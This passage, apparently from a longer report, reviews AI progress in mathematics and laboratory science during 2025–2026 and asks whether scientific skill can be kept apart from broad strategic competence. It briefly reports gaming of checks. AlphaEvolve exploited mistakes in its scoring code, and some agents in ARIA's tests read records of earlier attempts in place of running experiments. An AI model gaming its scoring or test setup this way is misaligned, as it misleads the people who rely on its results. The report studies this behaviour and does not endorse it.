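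A system that did all of this well would need a model of mathematicians as well as of mathematics. That model would be part of a world model, but it wouldn't have to include money, institutions or rivals. People can also do this work themselves and pass formal statements to a closed prover, though that would be slower.

### Specialised provers since 2024

Specialised provers soon solved nearly all the problems in the older tests. Jiang and colleagues show that the reported score on a set of 244 formal problems, mostly at the level of school competitions, rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% in July 2025. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that on the 2025 Putnam, a harder contest for undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and AxiomProver solved all 12. Aristotle performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

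Aristotle was the first AI system to autonomously solve an Erdős problem for which no one has found an earlier solution. However, its final run built on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose OpenAI model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

Newer provers are often built around a general-purpose model. Numina-Lean-Agent, which also solved all 12 Putnam problems, is a general coding agent with access to Lean and a search tool, and it had no special training in proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the two approaches on the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. A simple loop in which Gemini wrote proofs and Lean returned error messages also solved all nine, while AlphaProof by itself solved none. The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaProof, which used only its tree search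 and did no training on variants. The full system, which included AlphaProof, cost a half to a fifth as much as the simple loop on two problems, but more on most of the others.

Specialised tools can still make general-purpose models much better at formal proof. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) tested systems on translating theorems and their proofs into Lean. The AIProver model, which was trained for this task, succeeded on 36.7% and beat Aristotle. Among general coding agents, Claude Code's score rose from 41.9% to 79.8% when it used AIProver as an add-on, and Codex's rose from 34.1% to 62.4%. Separation under competition is therefore weaker in theorem proving than in protein structure prediction. A mathematician restricted to specialised provers could not use the most effective combination in this test, in which a general-purpose agent directed AIProver.

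## Mathematics by general-purpose models

In July 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. They worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28, with problems translated by hand and far more time.

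Specialised provers were still competitive at this point. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the same problems. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, dates both Aristotle's release and the launch of Axiom, another prover company, to October 2025. General-purpose models pulled ahead in 2026 on open problems, starting with obscure ones. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who suggested applying 20 techniques to 1,000 problems to see which ones they solve. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. Exactly six months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge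 released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How much planning people delegated

People left very different amounts of the planning to the models. At one extreme is OpenAI's October 2026 release, in which Retraction Watch counts 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, which counts 377 results, reports that almost all came from a simple prompt. The model therefore had to choose the method, order the work and decide when it had finished.

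But people drew up the list of problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says it had about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Human mathematicians need good judgement about which problems are both important and within reach, because they can attempt only a few hard ones in a career, but a model that can try all 4,000 doesn't need that judgement.

An Anthropic experiment from August comes a little closer to a model choosing its own problem. A non-mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude discarded about 650 ideas, used about 60 subagents (copies that each take on part of a job) and failed. While trying, it improved a related result about the Riemann zeta function that nobody had asked it to work on, raising a long-standing bound from 41.6% to 67.2%.

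People managed much more of the work on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

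OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work unfolded:

1. Researchers set an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to prove that they can break down.
2. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.
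3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents there from other problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean.

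The agents did the mathematics and coordinated within their groups, sending 2.7 million messages. People decided to abandon the other problems, which may have mattered as much as any single idea in the proof. OpenAI also had a useful hint, because it began after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost of "millions of dollars", which is much easier to justify if you think the problem has just become solvable.

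The rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Scientific American reports that they had spent about a year using Anthropic's models to develop an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains that this approach builds a solution in rounds, each adding small, rapid ripples that the slower flow amplifies until they take over. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

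Anthropic's first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also from September, required a different sort of planning, more like running a large engineering project than making a discovery. The agents had to divide an enormous proof into pieces, write each piece in Lean and make the pieces fit together. They didn't have to find the main ideas, because mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s. One researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days.

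HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, after 60 hours of work by the model and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits. Breaking a key of 128-bit strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, while breaking one of 64-bit strength takes about 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

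But HAWK's designers couldn't notice the attack, change the scheme or set a trap while Claude worked. Attacking a published scheme is a mathematical problem with a checkable answer, even though people designed the scheme to resist attackers. An attack on a defended computer network is a better test of strategy because the defenders can respond.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts as the sum

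ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) equals zero only when the real part of s is 1/2. It implies that prime numbers follow a smooth estimate closely. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is the estimate, then

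|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

for some constant C. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the square root of a trillion is only a million.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. He published no readable version, because Claude's attempts to write one had come to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so a bug in Lean's own kernel could not explain the result. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming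 standard set theory. The checkers worked on an exported copy, which malicious code in the original could not reach.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Claude and Alpöge's argument derives from one that Stepanov used for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a function with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a 20-fold zero at every solution, there can be at most 50 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero.

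Alpöge suggested combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the project towards a real setting that resembled the simplified one. This led the pair to chains of *theta lifts*, operations that carry functions from one system of symmetries to another, with each lift imitating one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum of length X, or a thousand lifts for a sum of length one million. Alpöge says this suggestion alone would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were tens of others like it. Claude had far outpaced him by the end of the project.

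The most famous result of the year therefore began with more expert guidance than the hundreds of smaller ones in October, so a result's importance is a poor guide to how much planning the AI did. It is also hard to predict which problems AI will solve next. After the August result, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* quoted the number theorist James Maynard, who saw no path from that result to the full hypothesis. He may have been right about that path, since Alpöge's timeline starts with a different result, which OpenAI announced on 6 October, and ends with the proof 41 days later. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035.

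Models are worse at explaining these proofs than at finding them. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from 20 November by how well "digested" they are. The breakdown of the Euler equations without any outside force ranks first, with a proof that people can read, and the Riemann hypothesis ranks last. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't verify the written argument.

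### A general-purpose model in a fixed loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is halfway between AlphaProof and these teams of agents in design. It puts Gemini inside an ordinary program that holds the goal fixed. The user provides a starting program that solves the problem badly and a scoring function that grades any solution. The outer program repeatedly selects some of the better programs found so far, has Gemini edit them, runs the new versions and keeps those with high scores.

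One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the obvious way takes 4³ = 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice, first to 2×2 blocks and then to the numbers within them, multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

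AlphaEvolve can improve a program over thousands of rounds without planning more than one edit ahead. It gives Gemini earlier attempts and their scores, but Gemini doesn't choose the problem, divide up the work or decide when to stop. The scaffold imposes these limits without changing Gemini's abilities, so anyone with access to Gemini could give it a freer role. The fixed goal also depends on the scoring function being correct. When Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later in 2025, they found it very good at exploiting mistakes in the scoring code.

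The design works best when partial success can be scored, as with a slightly faster algorithm. By contrast, a nearly complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be worthless if the missing step is impossible. This may be why the biggest results of 2026 came from agents with more freedom.

| Question | AlphaEvolve | The Navier–Stokes agents | Claude on the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
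| Who chose the problem? | The user | OpenAI's researchers | Alpöge |
| How is success checked? | By a scoring function that people write | By Lean | By Lean and several independent checkers |
| What does the system model? | Code and mathematics, plus whatever else Gemini learned from broad data | Mathematics and code, plus whatever else the model learned from broad data | The same |
| Over which actions, and how far ahead, does it search? | One edit at a time, judged by its score | Approaches, proof steps and messages to other agents, over 88 hours | Ideas and proof steps, in a project of 41 days that Alpöge steered |
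| What can it affect? | A collection of programs | Code and the other agents, with only a stored copy of the internet to read | The argument, the Lean code and Alpöge's own next ideas |
| What did people supply? | A starting program, the scoring function and the loop | Four versions of the problem, decisions about where to put agents, and prompts that shared ideas between groups | The simplified setting, the early direction and decades of number theory |

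### Why general-purpose models won

Mukunda (2026) argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI does well in mathematics because the field has plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. Curing cancer has none of these advantages, since experiments on living systems can take years. This is a good explanation of why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in medicine, but not of why general-purpose models overtook specialised provers, which had the same feedback and used it more systematically.

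One possible reason is that mathematics draws on general reasoning, so a model that learns to reason across many subjects also gets better at proofs. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim about red and blue cars. It would make scientific capability harder to separate from strategic competence in training, because learning mathematics might also make a model better at strategy.

In a 2025 paper, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 models that developers had trained further for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little in other areas. The researchers then trained one general-purpose model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produced its own solutions and was rewarded for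 correct answers, also improved its performance in other areas, such as science questions, coding and planning problems.

The second method matters more here because the leading companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But Qwen had already learned from broad data before the experiment, so the mathematical training may have taught it to make better use of knowledge it already had. A model that had only ever seen mathematics would have no such knowledge to use. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, a 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues, fits this interpretation. Of the six kinds of task it covered, mathematics, coding and science are common in the text that models first learn from, and models improved easily at these after training on other kinds. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, which are rarer in that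 text, models needed training on those tasks specifically.

Neither study measured general strategic competence. A planning problem with a known answer is much easier than keeping a company in business for a year. The studies give some reason to expect that intensive training on mathematics will make a general-purpose model better at other short, checkable tasks, but they provide very little evidence about longer or vaguer ones.

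Yudkowsky made a similar distinction after the Riemann proof. He expects its methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he fears this includes improving AI itself. He compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Many strategic tasks are hard to test because their results take years and depend on what other people do. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

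A simpler explanation is that specialised provers lost because developers chose to spend less on them. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which would be small for a general-purpose model, and companies have put far more computing power into models that they can sell for many purposes. If so, an equally expensive prover might have kept up.

The amount of computation used on each problem can't fully explain the results. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each on average. Claude's August result on the zeta function took 31 million in total, about as much as two or three of those agents. However, both models had already been extremely expensive to train, and the effects of that spending are much harder to separate from the effects of breadth.

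The last explanation is that general-purpose models have read more mathematics than any person or specialised prover, and can use methods from distant fields. Tao said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted in *Transformation*, wrote that Alpöge's proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". Noahpinion describes Google research in which a model used theorems from geometry to make progress on questions about algorithms. It also quotes a reader who points out that the human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on such a connection. Gerhard Frey had noticed that a counterexample to the theorem would produce a strange elliptic curve, which linked the problem to a different part of mathematics.

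This explanation is much more favourable to separation. The distant fields are still fields of mathematics, so a prover could read every mathematical paper and learn almost nothing about companies, governments or how to deceive people. Money surely helped in every case, but broad reading seems the most convincing of the three explanations for the Riemann hypothesis. It is less convincing for the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where the mathematics was known and the difficulty was in organising the work.

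### An experiment that could decide

The results of 2026 can't separate these explanations, because every winning model had broad training, a huge budget and wide mathematical reading all at once. To separate them, a developer could train three models with the same computing power and the same amount of practice at proofs:

- a *broad* model, which learns from general text as well as all of mathematics
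- an *all-mathematics* model, which learns only from mathematical text, formal proofs and the code needed to write them
- a *gapped* model, which is like the all-mathematics model but has read nothing from a few chosen fields.

The developer would then test the models on recent theorems none of them had seen. Some proofs would use only methods from the theorem's own field, and others would also use methods from the fields missing from the gapped model's training data.

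| Explanation | Broad against all-mathematics | All-mathematics against gapped |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | The broad model does better on both sorts of theorem | Little difference |
| Money and computing power | Little difference, since the budgets are equal | Little difference |
| Broad reading | Little difference | The gapped model does worse, mainly on theorems that need borrowed methods |

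The outcome would probably reflect a mixture of factors, and the sizes of the gaps would show how much each one contributes. The developer should also test how well the models run a simulated business against competitors, before and after they practice proofs. If the all-mathematics model improved at running the business, that would be the clearest evidence yet against separation in training, because that model would have had no business knowledge for the practice to draw out.

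The experiment has practical problems. There is far less mathematical text than general text, so the all-mathematics model would need a great deal of machine-written practice material, as AlphaProof did. A small version would be affordable but might mislead, since breadth might help only very large models. A full-sized version would cost as much as several leading models, and companies have little commercial reason to build a model that can discuss only mathematics. If the all-mathematics model did keep up, though, specialised systems could produce mathematics at the highest level, and restricting AI in this field would mean giving up much less than the record of 2026 suggests.

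## Agents that plan and run laboratory experiments

Lean can check a proof quickly, but an agent in biology or chemistry has to wait for cells to grow or reactions to finish, and the result may still be ambiguous. Yudkowsky called this kind of work "active science".

Most recent systems for this work share a basic design, which Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. A scaffold lets a general-purpose model search the literature, run code and keep notes between calls. Several copies of the model usually play different roles, including a critic, and the system revises its ideas in response to the criticism. Only a minority of these systems control laboratory equipment.

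### One experiment by Coscientist

Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2023, was one of the first. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, gave GPT-4 four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up equipment manuals and run an experiment. In one test they asked for two well-known reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon-based molecules. A liquid-handling robot held one plate of possible ingredients and an empty plate on a device that heats and shakes. The experiment went as follows:

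1. Coscientist searched the web for the conditions and proportions that each reaction needs. It used Wikipedia about half of the time.
2. It chose ingredients from the plate. Its choices varied between runs, but it made no chemical mistakes.
3. It calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot.
4. The program failed because it used the wrong name for a command. The heating device had come out after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist looked up the manual and corrected the program.
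5. The robot ran the new version, and chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

People chose the two reactions, stocked the plate and moved plates by hand, but they made no decisions during the run. Chemists already knew how to do both reactions, so the run tested Coscientist's ability to carry out a procedure and recover from an error. In another test, Coscientist had to work out which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It succeeded only after being prompted to think about how colours absorb light.

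Boiko and colleagues also tested whether Coscientist could learn from its results. They took two published sets of reactions, with a known yield for every combination of conditions, and gave it 20 attempts to find the best combination. They scored each attempt as

(yield − average yield) / (highest yield − average yield).

If the average yield is 40% and the highest is 90%, an attempt that yields 70% scores 0.6. Random choices score 0 on average. GPT-4's scores rose as it gathered results. On the one dataset where the researchers compared them, GPT-4 also beat Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing each experiment based on earlier results. The researchers were unsure whether GPT-4 had seen the data in training, though its poor first guesses suggest that it hadn't.

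### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's similarly named Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, and a supervising agent divides the work among agents that all run Google's Gemini models. Some propose hypotheses, and others criticise them using web searches. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in a tournament and gives them chess-style ratings, and another agent refines the hypotheses.

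Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as Co-Scientist spent longer on each goal, but its own agents awarded them. In a small test with human experts, Co-Scientist had the best average rank of four systems on 11 goals. Its lead was small, with an average of 2.36, where 1 is best and four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

The laboratory tests are better evidence. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the researchers limited the search to 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists looked at 30 of Co-Scientist's top suggestions and chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Binimetinib, one of the three, had already shown limited benefit in patients whose leukaemia had resisted earlier treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients.

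The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. It reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one line of leukaemia cells and at 180 nanomolar in a line of non-leukaemia cells. This gap suggests a dose could kill the cancer and spare healthy cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to treat those would also harm the non-leukaemia cells.

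Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports a test that compared Co-Scientist with an expert, Gary Peltz of Stanford University, at choosing existing drugs to test against liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Peltz picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs reduced the scarring and neither of Peltz's helped. Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five worked and the drugs had been divided between them at random, Co-Scientist's three would have included both 30% of the time.

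Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns how antibiotic resistance spreads among bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that carry resistance reach many different species. Before publishing their answer, they asked Co-Scientist the same question. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, and the first was correct: the DNA uses tails from different viruses to enter new hosts. This is impressive, but comparing two days with a decade is misleading, because Co-Scientist only proposed the answer, while the team also found a good question and did the experiments that showed the answer was right.

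### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of the process. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses, plans experiments, analyses the data and suggests what to do next. The scientific paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), more modestly calls the approach "semi-autonomous", and people still did the laboratory work.

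Robin runs on two older general-purpose models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia. Its developers used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It identified a process in retinal cells to target and suggested drugs that nobody had proposed for the disease. After the experiments, an agent called Finch analysed the results. Human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed its conclusions, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Robin also proposed follow-up studies, which identified possible new drug targets.

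The treatments still need animal studies and clinical trials. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's developers don't consider the discovery a "move 37", AlphaGo's unexpected move against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Kosmos analyzes data in runs of several hours, during which it reads thousands of papers and executes tens of thousands of lines of code, according to *Speak to a Protein*. Bisht and colleagues point out that with Kosmos, as with Robin, people specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success.

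### Choosing an experiment by calculation

An agent can choose its next experiment by ordinary calculation, without long-term goals. Adam, a robot scientist from the 2000s, chose its own experiments on yeast genes without a language model. Its creator, King, explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that Adam stored competing hypotheses in formal logic and picked experiments that would distinguish between them. Robots ran the experiments, and Adam updated the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

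One method for choosing is to calculate the *expected information gain*, which is how much a test should reduce uncertainty on average. If one hypothesis has probability p and its only rival has probability 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Uncertainty is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected gain from a test is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the test.

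Suppose a yeast cell needs a certain enzyme to grow without a nutrient, and either gene A or gene B makes the enzyme, with even odds. A biologist has two possible tests:

- *Delete gene A* and see whether the yeast stops growing. This happens 90% of the time if gene A makes the enzyme and 10% of the time, through experimental error, if gene B does.
- *Measure gene A's activity* when the nutrient is missing. The gene is active 80% of the time if it makes the enzyme, but also 60% of the time if it doesn't, because many genes respond to hunger.

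| | Delete gene A | Measure gene A's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 50% | 70% |
| Probability that gene A makes the enzyme, after a positive result | 90% | 57% |
| The same, after a negative result | 10% | 33% |
| Average uncertainty left | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |

Deleting the gene is about 15 times as informative. A short program with a domain model to supply the percentages can calculate this, and it needs no goal that lasts beyond the next test. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar point when they claim that a system without agency could design experiments. Yudkowsky was right that designing an experiment involves a search, but this search looks only one step ahead, doesn't favour either answer and doesn't have to allow for an opponent. King notes that nature doesn't try to deceive scientists, whereas people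 in business, politics and warfare often try to deceive each other.

A program that looks only one step ahead can choose badly. Suppose an instrument gives the right answer 70% of the time, and cleaning it would raise this to 90%. Cleaning reveals nothing about the genes, so the program will always choose another test, which gains 0.12 bits. But over two steps, cleaning and then testing gains 0.53 bits, while testing twice gains only 0.22. A program can avoid this mistake by comparing sequences of two or more steps, but it is then planning in the full sense, and the number of sequences grows quickly with their length.

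The calculation considers only the hypotheses someone has listed, so if gene C makes the enzyme, the deletion test will probably point to gene B. If deleting a gene takes two weeks and measuring its activity takes an afternoon, someone must also decide how much the extra time is worth.

Equipment can also fail in ways the program's percentages don't cover. When Boiko and colleagues had a remote laboratory run code that Coscientist had written, the machine injected an air bubble along with the sample. A program that models only genes A and B would treat the effect of a bubble as evidence about genes. King says more autonomous systems must be able to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment and recognise when an instrument isn't good enough.

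Finally, the calculation can't show that the question is a poor one. Some newer systems try to address this. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes one, SAGA, which can revise its goal when early results suggest that the original is unproductive.

### How well the agents reason

General-purpose models could in principle fill these gaps, since they can suggest a third gene or flag a possible bubble, but they often handle evidence badly. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a well-defined procedure, such as running a simulation of molecules. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a simulated solution using a limited amount of sample.

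The best agents nearly reached the maximum score on guided versions of some procedural tasks, but even the best scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two hypothesis tasks. The researchers then labelled each step in a sample of runs to show where an agent formed a hypothesis, gathered evidence or updated a belief. In 68% of these runs the agent ignored evidence it had gathered, and in 71% it never updated a belief. The agent revised a belief in response to a contradictory result in only 26% of the runs.

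Agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks, at 82%, yet they did best on those tasks. An agent with the right procedure can often finish without thinking about intermediate results, but this approach is unreliable when the procedure is unknown. In two of the hypothesis domains, the chance that an agent would succeed on all four to six attempts was below 5%.

Better scaffolds may not help agents much. The models' measured reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the variation in success that the researchers could account for, while the choice between two scaffolds explained 1.5%. On the harder tasks, showing an agent the first steps of a successful run didn't improve its results, and only a nearly complete solution did. However, both scaffolds were simple and fairly similar, and the models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are now well behind the best.

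A test from June 2026 used newer models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built an agent called Albert and put it in five simulated worlds with made-up laws of chemistry, physics, genetics, ecology and causation, so remembered science was little use. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert's five roles. An explorer makes the first observations, a theorist proposes hypotheses, a director chooses which to test, a technician runs the experiment, and a chronicler summarises old results when the record gets too long. Albert had up to 24 hours in each world to find about five laws.

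Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics. These results are the best of three attempts, and the scoring didn't penalise false laws, so they are better evidence of what the models can discover than of how far a scientist could trust them. Scores had risen considerably in six months with the same scaffold, which supports Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that the model matters most.

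In early runs, some agents found records of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old records are useful evidence, but they had to isolate the runs to keep the test fair. Adam could not have done this, because its hypotheses and actions concerned only yeast. A general-purpose model has abilities that the experiment doesn't require, and it may use them.

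In ARIA's other test, agents had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients from noisy measurements, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. Letting the models write code often changed how they worked without improving their results. Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini models often wrote ambitious search programs that ran out of time. The models differed more in how well they judged how much to search than in chemistry, and the information-gain calculation does not determine how much to search either.

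*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested agents on longer projects. The agents received the data and background literature for 40 published studies and had to produce comparable research without seeing the target paper. A score of 50 means the agent's research matched the paper, and the best agent, Claude Code, averaged 21.5. Agents often failed because they chose the wrong experimental procedure. The tasks involved only computation, so the agents didn't even have to deal with faulty equipment.

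### Whether better models will be enough

Bisht and colleagues argue that greater scale and better scaffolds alone can't turn current AI designs into autonomous natural scientists. They accept that AI is useful to scientists, and that autonomy is more feasible in mathematics, where a computer can check the work. Two of the five researchers also worked on the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

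One of their arguments is that people choose the problem before the system starts, and may choose whatever is easy to measure. For example, people looking for a better solid battery material might ask an AI to maximise ion conductivity and neglect whether anyone could manufacture the material. Another is that training models to give answers people prefer may push the models towards conventional ideas. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models for hypotheses in two scientific fields, the models gave similar ones.

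Bisht and colleagues also point out that published papers leave out most failures and much practical knowledge, such as which recipes work only with undocumented adjustments. This is a serious gap, but general strategic competence wouldn't fill it. They cite a 2016 study in which a narrow machine-learning model outperformed experienced chemists at predicting how to make certain crystals because it was trained on better data, including unpublished failed reactions.

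Google DeepMind's researchers are more optimistic about the same problem. In *Conjecture Machines*, they describe "skills", short instruction files that scientists can use to pass some of their practical knowledge on to an agent. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at the company, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight and adjusting their direction. Her colleague Vivek Natarajan warns that one invented claim deep in a report can invalidate the whole report, and that it may take an expert to find the claim.

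ARIA's results suggest that better models fix some of the weaknesses. But ARIA's simulated instruments return results quickly and never break, and Bisht and colleagues say that easily obtained, clear feedback makes autonomy easier. Rising scores in simulation are therefore weaker evidence of how agents would perform in a laboratory where a synthesis takes months and experts disagree about what it produced, as they did over the A-Lab.

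### The validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind argues that agents have made ideas abundant and that testing them is now the main constraint. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, but these laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields. Robots also can't make cells grow faster. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the developers of Robin and Co-Scientist also want better connections to automated laboratories.

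When testing takes up most of a project, an agent can save far more time by choosing better what to test than by choosing faster. Suppose each drug takes nine weeks to test. If the agent's first choice works and a scientist would have found a working drug only on the third try, the agent saves 18 weeks. An agent that produces a thousand plausible suggestions but can't rank them saves no laboratory time.

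Slow experiments reduce the advantage of an unrestricted agent, which makes separation easier to sustain under competition. But as ideas become easier to produce, choosing which ones to test becomes more valuable. That could make separation harder, because a good choice may depend on costs, patients and what other groups are doing.

### Which parts needed broad competence

| Question | Coscientist | Google's Co-Scientist | Robin |
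|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Its developers | The scientists who used it | Its developers chose the disease, and Robin proposed what to target |
| How is success checked? | By chemical analysis | By its own tournament, then by experts and laboratory tests | By laboratory tests, with people checking its analysis |
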